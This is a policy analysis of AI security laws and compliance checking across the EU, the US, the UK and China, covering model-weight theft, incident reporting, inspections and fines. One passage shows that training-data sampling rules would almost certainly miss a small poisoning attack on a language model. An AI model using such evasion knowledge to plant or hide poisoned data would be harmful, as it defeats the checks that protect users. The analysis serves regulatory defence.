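The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who sells or supplies covered AI in the EU, wherever they are based. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its data, keep logs and documentation, and allow for human oversight. The system must also have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act lists poisoning training data and tampering with pre-trained components among the attacks to guard against. Developers need written agreements with their component suppliers,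 but the makers of most free open-source tools are exempt.

If the benefits agency were in France, a chatbot that assessed whether a claimant qualified would probably be high-risk, but one that only explained the rules probably would not.

The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The European standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline for the technical standards that would explain how to comply, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. The Parliament and member states agreed on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the one that assesses claims, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The late standards delayed the law because companies and assessors cannot do much with a requirement for "appropriate" cybersecurity until someone writes the details, which is a practical weakness of outcome-based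 law.

The duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and the infrastructure they run on.

The details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer decides in advance which risks it will accept, sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model, and usually brings in outside evaluators. The developer also states which attackers its security should stop. These must include outside criminals and insiders, which roughly corresponds to RAND's SL3. The developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach,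 such as the theft of model weights, within five days.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses still has to comply with the Act and show how it does so. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

A small firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model will rarely take on the duties for general-purpose models. Under Commission guidelines, it normally takes them on only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. It could still have duties as the developer of a high-risk system, for instance if it sold the finished product for assessing benefit claims.

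The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware products more generally. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to design their products securely, fix vulnerabilities and check the outside components they include. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in a product. The law could help with cases like LiteLLM, where a buyer may have no contract with the library's maintainers, because a company that sells a product containing the library is responsible for checking it. But the law generally does not cover services that customers use only through a website, which would exclude many chatbots.

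### American states

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points to signs, in state laws and elsewhere, of an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain in their frameworks how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased model weights.

SB 53 sets no minimum level of protection. A developer that promised SL2 and achieved it would comply, while one that promised SL4 and reached only SL3 could be in breach. The law therefore gives developers a reason to promise less, though customers and critics may press them to promise more.

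California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's best model, the developer might therefore not have to report the theft to California, while under the EU code it would have five days to report it.

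New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 follows this approach and adds annual independent audits from 2028. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reports and whistleblowers (Tam, *United States*).

Wiblin reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state passed several more AI safety laws in the autumn and that its governor has recommended stronger ones. The recommended laws would allow emergency shutdown orders, require continuing independent evaluation of major developers, and let the state cap the computing power companies use for AI research done by AI. The recommendations are not yet law, and the legislature returns on 7 December 2026.

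### The UK code and China's rules

The UK has no statute like these. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, but only with developers' agreement (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). In January 2025 the government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI. Its 13 principles cover systems of any size, from design to the disposal of old models and data.

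The UK code deals more directly with suppliers than the state laws do. An operator that uses a poorly documented model has to write down its reasons, assess the risk and add safeguards. This rule would be useful for the benefits agency's vendor, which may not know what was in its base model's training data.

ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223, announced in January 2026. The standard distinguishes requirements from recommendations, so a buyer can cite it in a contract and ask an assessor to check a supplier against it. Following the standard does not by itself prove compliance with the AI Act, whose supporting standards come from other bodies.

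China's rules are closer to an approval system. Under measures in force since August 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The measures do not cover models that a company uses only for research or internal work.

A Chinese technical document from 2024, later the basis for a national standard, shows how prescriptive such rules can be. Reviewers check at least 4,000 randomly chosen training items, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer. Most of the 31 risks listed in the document concern content, from political speech to discrimination.

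Fixed numbers make compliance easy to check, but this sampling rule would do little against deliberate poisoning. In the experiment described earlier, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A random sample of 4,000 documents would have only about a 0.6% chance of including any of them.

| Rules | Who they cover | Safety testing | Security | Suppliers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
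| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers of AI for listed uses and products | Risk management and tests before sale | "Appropriate" protection, including against poisoning | Written agreements with most component suppliers | Usually reported within 15 days |
| EU AI Act and code, systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Evaluations and simulated attacks | Protection against criminals and insiders at least | Information for companies that build on the model | 2 to 15 days under the code |
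| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of products with digital elements | Regular security tests | Secure design and updates | Checks on components, and an SBOM | First warning within 24 hours |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties for those above $500 million in revenue | Published methods and results | Published plan for protecting unreleased weights | No specific duty | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
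| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Published framework | Part of the framework | Not a focus | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Published framework, with annual audits from 2028 | Part of the framework | Not a focus | Reported to the state |
| UK code and EN 304 223 (voluntary) | Developers and operators of AI systems | Security tests before release | Controls throughout the system's life | Written reasons for using poorly documented components | A response plan |
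| China's generative AI rules | Providers of public services | Assessment before launch, with fixed pass marks | General cybersecurity and data laws | Other companies' base models must be registered | Larger cybersecurity incidents within four hours |

### The US order of 2 June 2026

No US federal law imposes comparable duties on frontier developers. The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an order President Trump signed on 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners.

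The director of the NSA decides which models the order covers, using classified tests of their cyber abilities. The order sets deadlines for agencies but no minimum standard for how developers protect their model weights. It also rules out treating its section on frontier models as authority for compulsory licensing.

Developers may still find it hard to stay out of the framework. Levi and colleagues warn that those who do could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects that wide participation could make the framework the expected standard of care. The classified tests would make this awkward, since developers cannot comment on them and may not know in advance whether a model will qualify.

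The order also did not stop officials from using other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department demanded licences for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export rules. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), one bill that would require approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. The accord is voluntary and focuses on measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external auditors. The deadline makes the promise easier to check but does not create a statutory penalty for breaking it.

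### What the federal bills would make compulsory

Three proposals before Congress would put much of this into law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test | Main compulsory element |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Federal safety standards that models must meet before internal or external use |
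| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before an advanced model's release |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent organisations | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the act would require safety frameworks and incident reports and introduce civil penalties. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem, given the pace of AI progress.

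Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, shows how definitions can defeat a law's purpose. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and to report incidents within 15 days. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The breach began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it. The bill would also cover only operators that earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Read literally, that would exclude any system in its first year on sale.

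Congress also has to decide whether federal law should override state laws. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a June draft called the Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on model development for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought this provision made it harmful on balance. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft and originally kept a version of the provision. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

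Democrats will control Congress from January, and some Republicans support mandatory rules for frontier models. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cautions that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law hard to predict.

### The case for binding standards

Developers may spend too little on security partly because they fear falling behind rivals that spend less. Mitch and colleagues suggest that a common requirement reduces this fear because each company can trust that its competitors face the same rule. Even developers that want better security may therefore need a law before they can spend more on it without losing their competitive position.

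The company with the weakest security can also ignore voluntary standards. Suppose five developers have equally capable models, and four protect their weights at SL4 while the fifth stays at SL2. A hostile state would steal the fifth developer's weights, and the other four would have spent heavily for little public benefit.

The North American electricity grid had a similar problem, because one utility's failure could spread to the rest. Its industry body ran voluntary reliability standards for years, but some companies did not fully follow them. After the largest blackout in the grid's history, in 2003, the body got the legal power to penalise companies that did not comply. AI developers are less closely connected than utilities, but the comparison holds for theft because an attacker needs to steal only one copy of a frontier model.

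### Weak practice, large firms and work abroad

The most serious objection is that a law may lock in weak practice. The guidance for chemical plants, for example, is a decade old. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that favours independent verifiers, argues in remarks published by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and freezing them will not work for a technology that changes this fast. Amending an outdated law could take as long as passing a new one. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to formal bill in only seven weeks. But the bill had still not become law by early December.

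A weak law could also remove the pressure for a better one. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warned that it could forestall stronger rules. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined tougher rules on 30 November, including independent tests and government power to block unsafe models.

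The worst combination would be a low federal standard that stopped states from setting higher ones. Legislators can reduce the risk of locking in outdated controls by putting the controls in a technical standard with an expiry date. They also need a fallback in case the replacement is late, as happened in the EU. Letting the whole law expire would be worse. Congress let the chemical plant programme's authority lapse in 2023, and the government can no longer enforce it.

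Binding rules can also favour large firms, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If assessments and paperwork cost $5 million a year, they would take 1% of the revenue of a developer with $500 million in sales and half the revenue of one with $10 million. The thresholds in the state laws mostly prevent this. The EU's high-risk duties are a greater concern because they depend on a system's use, so they can apply to small firms. The Act offers small firms some relief, such as simpler documentation, but a firm selling software that assesses benefit claims still has to make it safe. Exempting the firm entirely would shift the risk to claimants.

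The third objection is that strict rules will push work abroad or help Chinese competitors that do not face them. The threat to move is probably weaker in the short term than developers suggest. Wiblin argues that they could not move all their researchers out of California within months, and that the state's laws can, within limits, apply to companies that do business there. The EU's rules likewise apply to American developers that want European customers. A developer may still withhold a product. In 2024, Meta kept its multimodal Llama models out of the EU, citing unpredictable regulation.

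Security duties should apply both to developers that train models in a country and to those that sell them there. A law that covered only sales would not protect the weights of a model trained locally for the developer's own use. A law that covered only local training would give developers a reason to build elsewhere, and over several years they have more choice about where to build training clusters and hire staff. Even if the law covered both, people in the country could still download a model whose weights were trained and published abroad.

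## Checking compliance and acting on breaches

Companies hold most of the evidence about whether they follow AI security laws and contracts. Laws written for AI are too new to show which checks work best. American rules for hospitals, defence contractors, card payments and chemical plants have a longer record, but much of it is discouraging.

### Seven ways to check one rule

If a law required a frontier developer to have two people approve every copy of its model weights, a regulator could check compliance in at least seven ways.

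| Method | How it would check the rule | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | A senior manager signs a statement that the rule is in force | Engineers who share a login and approve their own requests |
| Document review | A reviewer reads the policy and the approval records | Copies that never entered the records |
| Third-party assessment | An accredited assessor interviews staff and traces a sample of copies | Copies outside the sample, and changes after the visit |
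| Inspection | An official arrives and asks an engineer to try copying a file alone | Other sites, and other days |
| Penetration testing | Hired attackers try to get a copy without approval | Routes that the rules of the test forbid, such as bribery |
| Continuous monitoring | Software matches each copy with two approvals | Machines that the software does not cover |
| Whistleblowers | An engineer reports that colleagues approve requests without reading them | Anything that no employee notices or dares to report |

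Self-attestation is the cheapest way to check compliance, but it can be wrong even if the manager who signs it is honest, because someone who knows the policy well may not know what happens in the server room. A third-party assessment is better at finding such errors, but the company usually chooses and pays the assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient.

A penetration test can prove that a system has a weakness, but a failed attempt to break in is only limited evidence that the system is secure. The testers may have had three weeks and a ban on threatening staff, while a state agency would have neither limit. AI has made some of this testing cheap. The median run in the UK test described earlier cost $168, so a developer could afford to repeat a simulated break-in after every major change to its network. It would first have to decide whether to run a model with those abilities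 near its own weights.

Regulators usually combine methods. Mitch and colleagues found that many use reports and automated scans to decide where to send inspectors. The US nuclear regulator, for example, collects performance figures from every plant and concentrates its inspections on those with repeated or serious problems. This saves effort, but a company that reports nothing may look safer than one that reports honestly, so some inspections should be random.

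Inspectors also often advise companies on how to fix the problems they find. Small firms with no security staff benefit most. An inspector who recommended a control may be reluctant to fail it at the next visit, so a different person should do the follow-up.

### What audits of the older rules found

Since 2017, US defence contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information, such as some engineering drawings, have had to follow a NIST security standard called SP 800-171. For years the Defense Department mostly relied on them to certify their own compliance. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) describes a 2019 audit of nine contractors that had done so, which found that they were not meeting many of the required controls, including some of the most basic. According to Mitch and colleagues, the problems included missing multifactor login and poor protection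 of the sensitive information.

In 2022, the department's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*. Ten is a small sample, but if 30% of all contractors had complied and the ten had been picked at random, the chance of all ten failing would have been under 3%.

Judging how insecure these contractors were is harder. The standard has 110 controls, and missing one is a violation. A contractor with a 97% chance of meeting each control, independently of the others, would have about a 3.5% chance of meeting them all. A regulator therefore needs to know which controls companies missed, as well as how many companies missed any. The 2019 result is more worrying because the missing controls were ones that stop ordinary criminals.

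In the early years of the US health-privacy rules, the health department relied mainly on organisations' self-assessments and rarely audited anyone without a complaint or a breach. When it began auditing a sample on its own initiative, it found widespread violations, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. But in 2024 the department's inspector general concluded that the audits covered too little to show whether the records were safe.

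Automated checks have also passed companies that should have failed. Firms that handle payment cards must have their networks scanned for known vulnerabilities, but independent evaluations found that some approved scanners did not detect these flaws consistently. As a result, companies with serious unresolved weaknesses sometimes received certificates. A regulator that relies on scanners, including for AI systems, should regularly test them on a dummy network with planted flaws.

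When checks are slow, agencies may turn to products that have not been approved. FedRAMP could not keep up with the number of cloud companies applying, so some agencies used services it had not authorised. If the benefits agency had to wait a year for an approved chatbot, its staff might start pasting claimants' letters into an unapproved one.

The US chemical-security programme had inspectors and site plans, but it lapsed in 2023 because Congress did not renew the law it depended on. More than 89 million people live or work within two miles of the sites it covered.

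### The suspended checks on defence contractors

The Defense Department created CMMC, its certification programme for contractors, because self-attestation had worked badly. An early version would have required most suppliers to be audited. After suppliers objected, the department cut the number needing an audit from 221,286 to 78,085, according to Schoemaker. The first phase began in November 2025 and let contractors assess themselves. In the second, due on 10 November 2026, many contractors with sensitive information would have needed a third-party assessment to win a contract.

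On 13 July 2026 the department suspended the second phase and began a 60-day review. The suspension may also delay the department's security rules for AI contractors, which have to build on CMMC.

The main reason for the suspension was cost. According to MeriTalk, the department cited Small Business Administration estimates that each certification costs a small business $593,800 if it needs a third-party assessment and about $388,600 if it can assess itself. On these figures, a firm that assesses itself would save roughly $205,000 but still face about 65% of the cost.

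The Pentagon's own estimate was much lower, at about $102,000 for a small company's first third-party assessment. About $31,000 of that would go to the assessor, and most of the rest would pay for preparation. The total comes to about $34,000 a year over the three years a certificate lasts. The estimate leaves out the cost of installing the controls because the Pentagon reasoned that contractors should have had them since 2017. CSIS points out that some critics confuse the cost of being secure with the cost of proving it. A firm that has neglected its security for nine years will find the programme very expensive, but mostly because it has to install controls it was already required to have.

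Even so, the costs are hard on very small firms. At a House hearing on 18 November, the head of a five-person company said it had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, the assessor and any necessary repairs, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. That is nearly $40,000 per employee, and the company would have to pay before knowing whether it would win any work.

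Large contractors added to the problem by demanding the higher certification from subcontractors that did not handle sensitive information, in case they later did. The Small Business Administration's statement welcoming the suspension said small firms had warned about these burdens for months (SBA, 2026).

A shortage of assessors also pushed up the price. In late 2025 the programme had 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors. If all 78,085 companies needed a certificate every three years, each assessor would have to cover about 41 a year. Assessors work in teams, so if each team had three members, there would be 211 teams, and each would have to finish an assessment roughly every two working days. The phased start would have spread out the initial rush but not reduced the long-term load. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, cited "severe shortages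 in third-party assessment capacity" among the reasons for the pause, according to MeriTalk. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), an association of government suppliers, supported the pause on similar grounds.

Davies also argued in September that "Compliance doesn't equal security" because an assessment checks only one point in time. She added that CMMC did not address how to protect a manufacturing line. Both criticisms are fair, but they apply at least as much to self-assessment, the form of assessment that remains.

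The Cyber AB, which accredits the programme's assessors, told the department that there is "absolutely no substitute" for third-party verification and that self-attestation had already failed. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the audits of 2019 and 2022 support its view. CSIS adds that a stolen weapons design does the same damage whether the firm it came from is small or large.

Before the programme ran into problems, GAO, Congress's audit office, had recommended that the department identify and plan for outside factors that could seriously affect the programme, and the department had agreed. GAO also warned that using waivers to cope with a shortage of assessors would defeat the programme's purpose. Suspending the whole phase avoids issuing many individual waivers but has much the same effect on security.

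### What the department decided

The department made the suspension binding on 3 September, eight days before the review was due to end. In a memo, it told contracting officers to remove third-party assessments from open competitions and existing contracts. More than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to the review had favoured a pause and some reform, but respondents chose to take part, and many would have had to pay for the assessments.

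The security rules stay in force. Contractors must still assess their own compliance, and a senior official must confirm it every year. The Department of Defense said in its implementing instructions that it would continue "select Government-led assessments", so the government may still check a contractor's compliance.

By late October the review's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The third-party phase was still on hold at the time of the hearing on 18 November. The witness from the five-person company said the task force had concluded that clearer marking of sensitive information would do most to reduce the number of firms facing these costs. Clearer marking seems a better reform than weaker checks, because a supplier may now have to protect a whole package of documents when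 nobody has said which page is sensitive. But marking has limits, because subcontractors often need a complete engineering drawing to do their part of the work, according to another witness, who co-owns a machine shop.

Some companies have kept the outside checks anyway. In a survey by the assessment firm Redspin, 78.2% of contractors said they already had the certificate or were still working towards it, and 21.9% had delayed or slowed down, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Only 23.3% of the large contractors surveyed were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors. Redspin sells these assessments, and firms that care about certification were probably more likely to answer. But large contractors do have a reason to keep the requirement, since they may suffer if a subcontractor loses their data.

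The episode suggests that assessments of AI suppliers should become compulsory only once there are more assessors, and only for systems whose theft or failure would do serious harm. It also suggests helping small firms with the cost. Several states already offer grants to defence suppliers, and CSIS proposes ten-year federal loans.

### How many inspectors it takes

The office that enforces the US health-privacy rules covers more than a million organisations. At one point it had 60 investigators, or about one for every 17,000 organisations. An investigator who completed one thorough check a week would need more than 300 years to check that many. Between 2010 and 2023 the investigative staff fell by 30%, while complaints and breaches rose substantially.

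Inspections of frontier AI developers are much easier to staff. There are about five such developers, so 60 inspectors would allow 12 for each. The inspectors could work on site all year, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors do at American nuclear power plants, and see how developers behave when they are not preparing for a visit. The government evaluators proposed in the SAFE AI Act would have a similar role.

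Permanent inspectors can become too friendly with the people they inspect, so the regulator should rotate them. It also has to retain them, and anyone who can judge the security of a frontier training cluster could probably earn far more working for the developer that owns it. Losing three inspectors would badly weaken a team of 12.

Far too many firms build on other companies' models for a regulator to place resident inspectors at each one, and new firms appear constantly. If a regulator randomly audited 1% of these firms each year, a firm would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without an audit. Most of the checking would have to come from customers, automated tests and complaints.

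A regulator can cover more of the supply chain by concentrating on the few companies that many others depend on, such as model developers and cloud hosts. One inspection of a host covers the servers of thousands of customers. But it would not show whether the benefits agency's vendor lets the chatbot open the wrong claimant's file, because the vendor controls which files the chatbot can open. The agency is much better placed than a regulator to check this, because it can test the chatbot whenever it likes.

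### Corrective plans, lost contracts and publicity

When regulators find a breach, they usually first ask the company to fix it. Mitch and colleagues found that most of the schemes they studied reserved penalties for serious, repeated or wilful violations. More often, the company had to write a corrective plan with specific steps and deadlines. This approach makes sense when an inspector finds a missing control before anyone has exploited it, because an honest company will be more willing to reveal problems if it expects help.

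A regulator or buyer can also withdraw an approval or a contract. FedRAMP can suspend a cloud service's authorisation, and the nuclear regulator can revoke a plant's licence. A power company cannot operate the plant without that licence, but an AI developer with plenty of commercial customers can stay in business without federal ones. Cancelling a contract may also hurt the buyer. If the benefits agency dropped its vendor overnight, claimants would lose the chatbot, so the agency would do better to stop new orders first and have a replacement ready.

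Publicity costs the government little. The US health department lists every breach of health records that affects more than 500 people on a public site known as the "wall of shame". A similar list of AI developers' failed inspections could influence customers, insurers and potential recruits. The regulator should leave out technical details until the developer has fixed the problem, because they would help attackers.

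### Lawsuits over false statements

An important advantage of self-attestation is that a false signature can be the basis of a lawsuit. Under the US False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so an executive who signs without checking is at risk. Whistleblowers can bring these suits and keep a share of what the government recovers, typically 15% to 30%.

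Holland & Knight (2026) argues that suspending third-party assessments increases this risk for defence contractors. Without an outside assessment, contractors have no independent evidence that they complied, only their own records, which a current or former employee's recollection may contradict. The firm cites recent settlements of $4.6 million for inflated security scores and $875,000 for missing controls and false scores.

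A larger settlement followed on 3 November 2026, when ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million. The companies worked on contracts for the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. The government alleged that between 2018 and 2024 they claimed payment while knowing they had not met their security obligations, according to The Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). They allegedly lacked required security plans for long periods and stored sensitive engineering documents with a cloud company without making sure it met the required standard.

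The government did not allege that anyone had broken in. A case can rest on a difference between what a company certified and what it did, which makes the Act useful for AI, where a theft may never be discovered. But the Act applies only where government money is involved, so it would not cover a developer that sells only to private customers. It would also be of limited use against a developer that has promised very little, because few of its promises could turn out to be false.

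The process is also slow. The conduct in the ILC case allegedly lasted almost seven years, and the settlement took another two. An AI developer can train several generations of models in that time.

### Fines and what developers earn

California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table compares these and other amounts with the revenue of two hypothetical developers, one at California's $500 million threshold and one with $40 billion a year.

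| Sanction | Share of $500 million | Share of $40 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Largest SB 53 fine for one violation | 0.2% | 0.0025% |
| A settlement the size of ILC's, $13 million | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Loss of a $200 million contract | 40% | 0.5% |
| Largest EU fine for a general-purpose model | About 3% | 3%, or $1.2 billion |

The larger developer would take about 13 minutes to earn enough to pay California's maximum fine, so the money itself would not matter to it. The fine could still matter if it came with a lawsuit or if it frightened investors.

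A fine deters a company that thinks only about money if

F × p > S

where F is the fine, p is the chance of being caught, and S is what the company saves by breaking the rule. Suppose a developer could save $20 million a year by skipping a security programme, and a regulator had a 25% chance of noticing. The fine would have to exceed $80 million. California would need to prove more than 80 separate violations to reach that amount, while the EU's limit allows it for any developer with more than about $2.7 billion in revenue.

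The formula also shows why inspections and fines depend on each other. If better inspections raised the chance of being caught from 25% to 80%, a fine of $25 million would be enough. Without inspections, a company might think it reasonable to risk even the EU's maximum fine.

Legislators should tie fines to revenue, as the EU does. However, a fine of 3% of revenue would be zero for a start-up that has raised $5 billion but has no sales. The EU's alternative maximum of €15 million partly solves this, but a limit on further training would probably give such a company a stronger reason to comply.

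### Enforcement under AI laws so far

Regulators have had little time to impose fines under the laws on frontier models, since SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and the Commission's enforcement powers began that August. A regulator normally has to gather evidence and hear the company's side before fining it, so a lack of big cases in the first year would be weak evidence of how strict the regulator will be.

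China has acted on a larger scale, mainly over registration and content. In June 2025 its internet regulator said the first stage of a campaign against misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 products. The campaign's targets included services that offered generative AI to the public without registering. This shows that a state can police many services when breaches are easy to see from outside, but outsiders cannot easily see whether a developer guards its model weights properly.

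The US federal government's strongest actions against AI companies in 2026 relied on older or more general laws. These actions included the export order on Fable 5 and the exclusion of DeepSeek and Anthropic. None of them followed an inspection that found weak protection of model weights.

### Why AI is harder to police

The theft of a model can be harder to notice than the theft of a truckload of chemicals, because the original stays on the developer's servers and the copying may leave only a few odd entries in a log. The EU code's deadline for reporting stolen weights does not help if the developer never notices the theft. A year without reports could mean good security or poor detection.

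Regulators can test whether a developer would notice the theft of a model. An authorised team could put a harmless file the size of the model in a protected area and try to take it out. If the team removed the whole file without setting off an alarm, the regulator would have clear evidence that the developer could miss a theft, before a real one occurred. An alarm would show only that the developer can detect the methods the team used, which may not include those of a foreign intelligence agency.

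Models also change much more often than certificates are renewed. If a model is updated weekly, a three-year certificate would cover about 156 versions, but the assessor would have examined only one. The developer's buildings, staff vetting and approval rules change more slowly, so an annual assessment can cover them reasonably well. For the model itself, the assessor should check how the developer approves new versions, and automated tests should run on every version. This leaves the developer to decide which changes are too small to need a new assessment, and many small changes can add up to a large one.

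An accurate report on a frontier developer's security weaknesses would also show attackers how to steal its model. To avoid this, inspectors could read the most sensitive records on the developer's premises, keep no copies, and publish only whether the developer passed. This would protect the details, but customers and critics would have to trust the inspectors' judgement. After a few years, a second team could review old inspections to see whether that trust was justified.

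The shortage of assessors may be worse than in the defence programme, because a frontier assessment requires people who understand both AI training and espionage. The White House's deadline for hiring auditors and the annual audits in Illinois will add to demand. Schoemaker recommends using private assessors to make up for the government's lack of staff but leaving the final decision to officials. The government could also assign an assessor to each developer and recover the cost through a fee. This would prevent developers from choosing a lenient assessor but would not increase the number of qualified people.

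The hardest problem is that nobody can undo a theft of model weights. A hospital that loses patient records can warn the patients, and a chemical plant may recover its stolen stock, but a developer can change every password after a theft and the thief will still have the model. Corrective plans and fines are still useful because they can make the next theft less likely.

A law could therefore require a developer to pass a security inspection before it starts a large training run, just as a nuclear plant needs a licence before it operates. It could also let the regulator order a developer to disconnect its weights at once if inspectors find a serious vulnerability. To avoid another dispute like the one over Fable 5, the law should specify what evidence is enough for such an order and give the developer a hearing within days. A false alarm might still delay training by a week, but that is reasonable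 if the alternative is losing the model to a hostile state.

### Developers in other countries

A regulator's inspectors usually have no right to enter a building in another country, and its fines may be impossible to collect there. One example from data-protection law is Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-recognition database from photographs on the internet. France's regulator fined it €20 million in 2022 and €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying with the first decision. The Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU and has argued that EU law does not apply to it.

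The EU's AI Act tries to reduce this problem by requiring most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. This gives the regulator someone to question, but the representative may know little about the developer's security and hold none of its money.

Barring the developer from the market is a stronger threat. It should work on a company that earns much of its revenue from European customers, but it has no effect on a company that does not want those customers. It also cannot remove an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The six Chinese companies that US agencies accused of distillation would also have little reason to let American inspectors see their training records.

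Allied governments could accept each other's inspections, which would spare developers from repeating the same assessment in several countries and make better use of scarce assessors. They would first have to agree on who may see the results and on a common standard, since developers could otherwise seek certification in whichever country has the most lenient inspectors.

When a government cannot enforce its rules against a foreign developer, it can still regulate the local companies that use the developer's models. It could fine the benefits agency's vendor for using a model that no approved assessor had examined, if it could identify the model in the product. The vendor could test the model's answers and run it on a secure server in its own country, but it could not inspect how the developer had protected the model during training.
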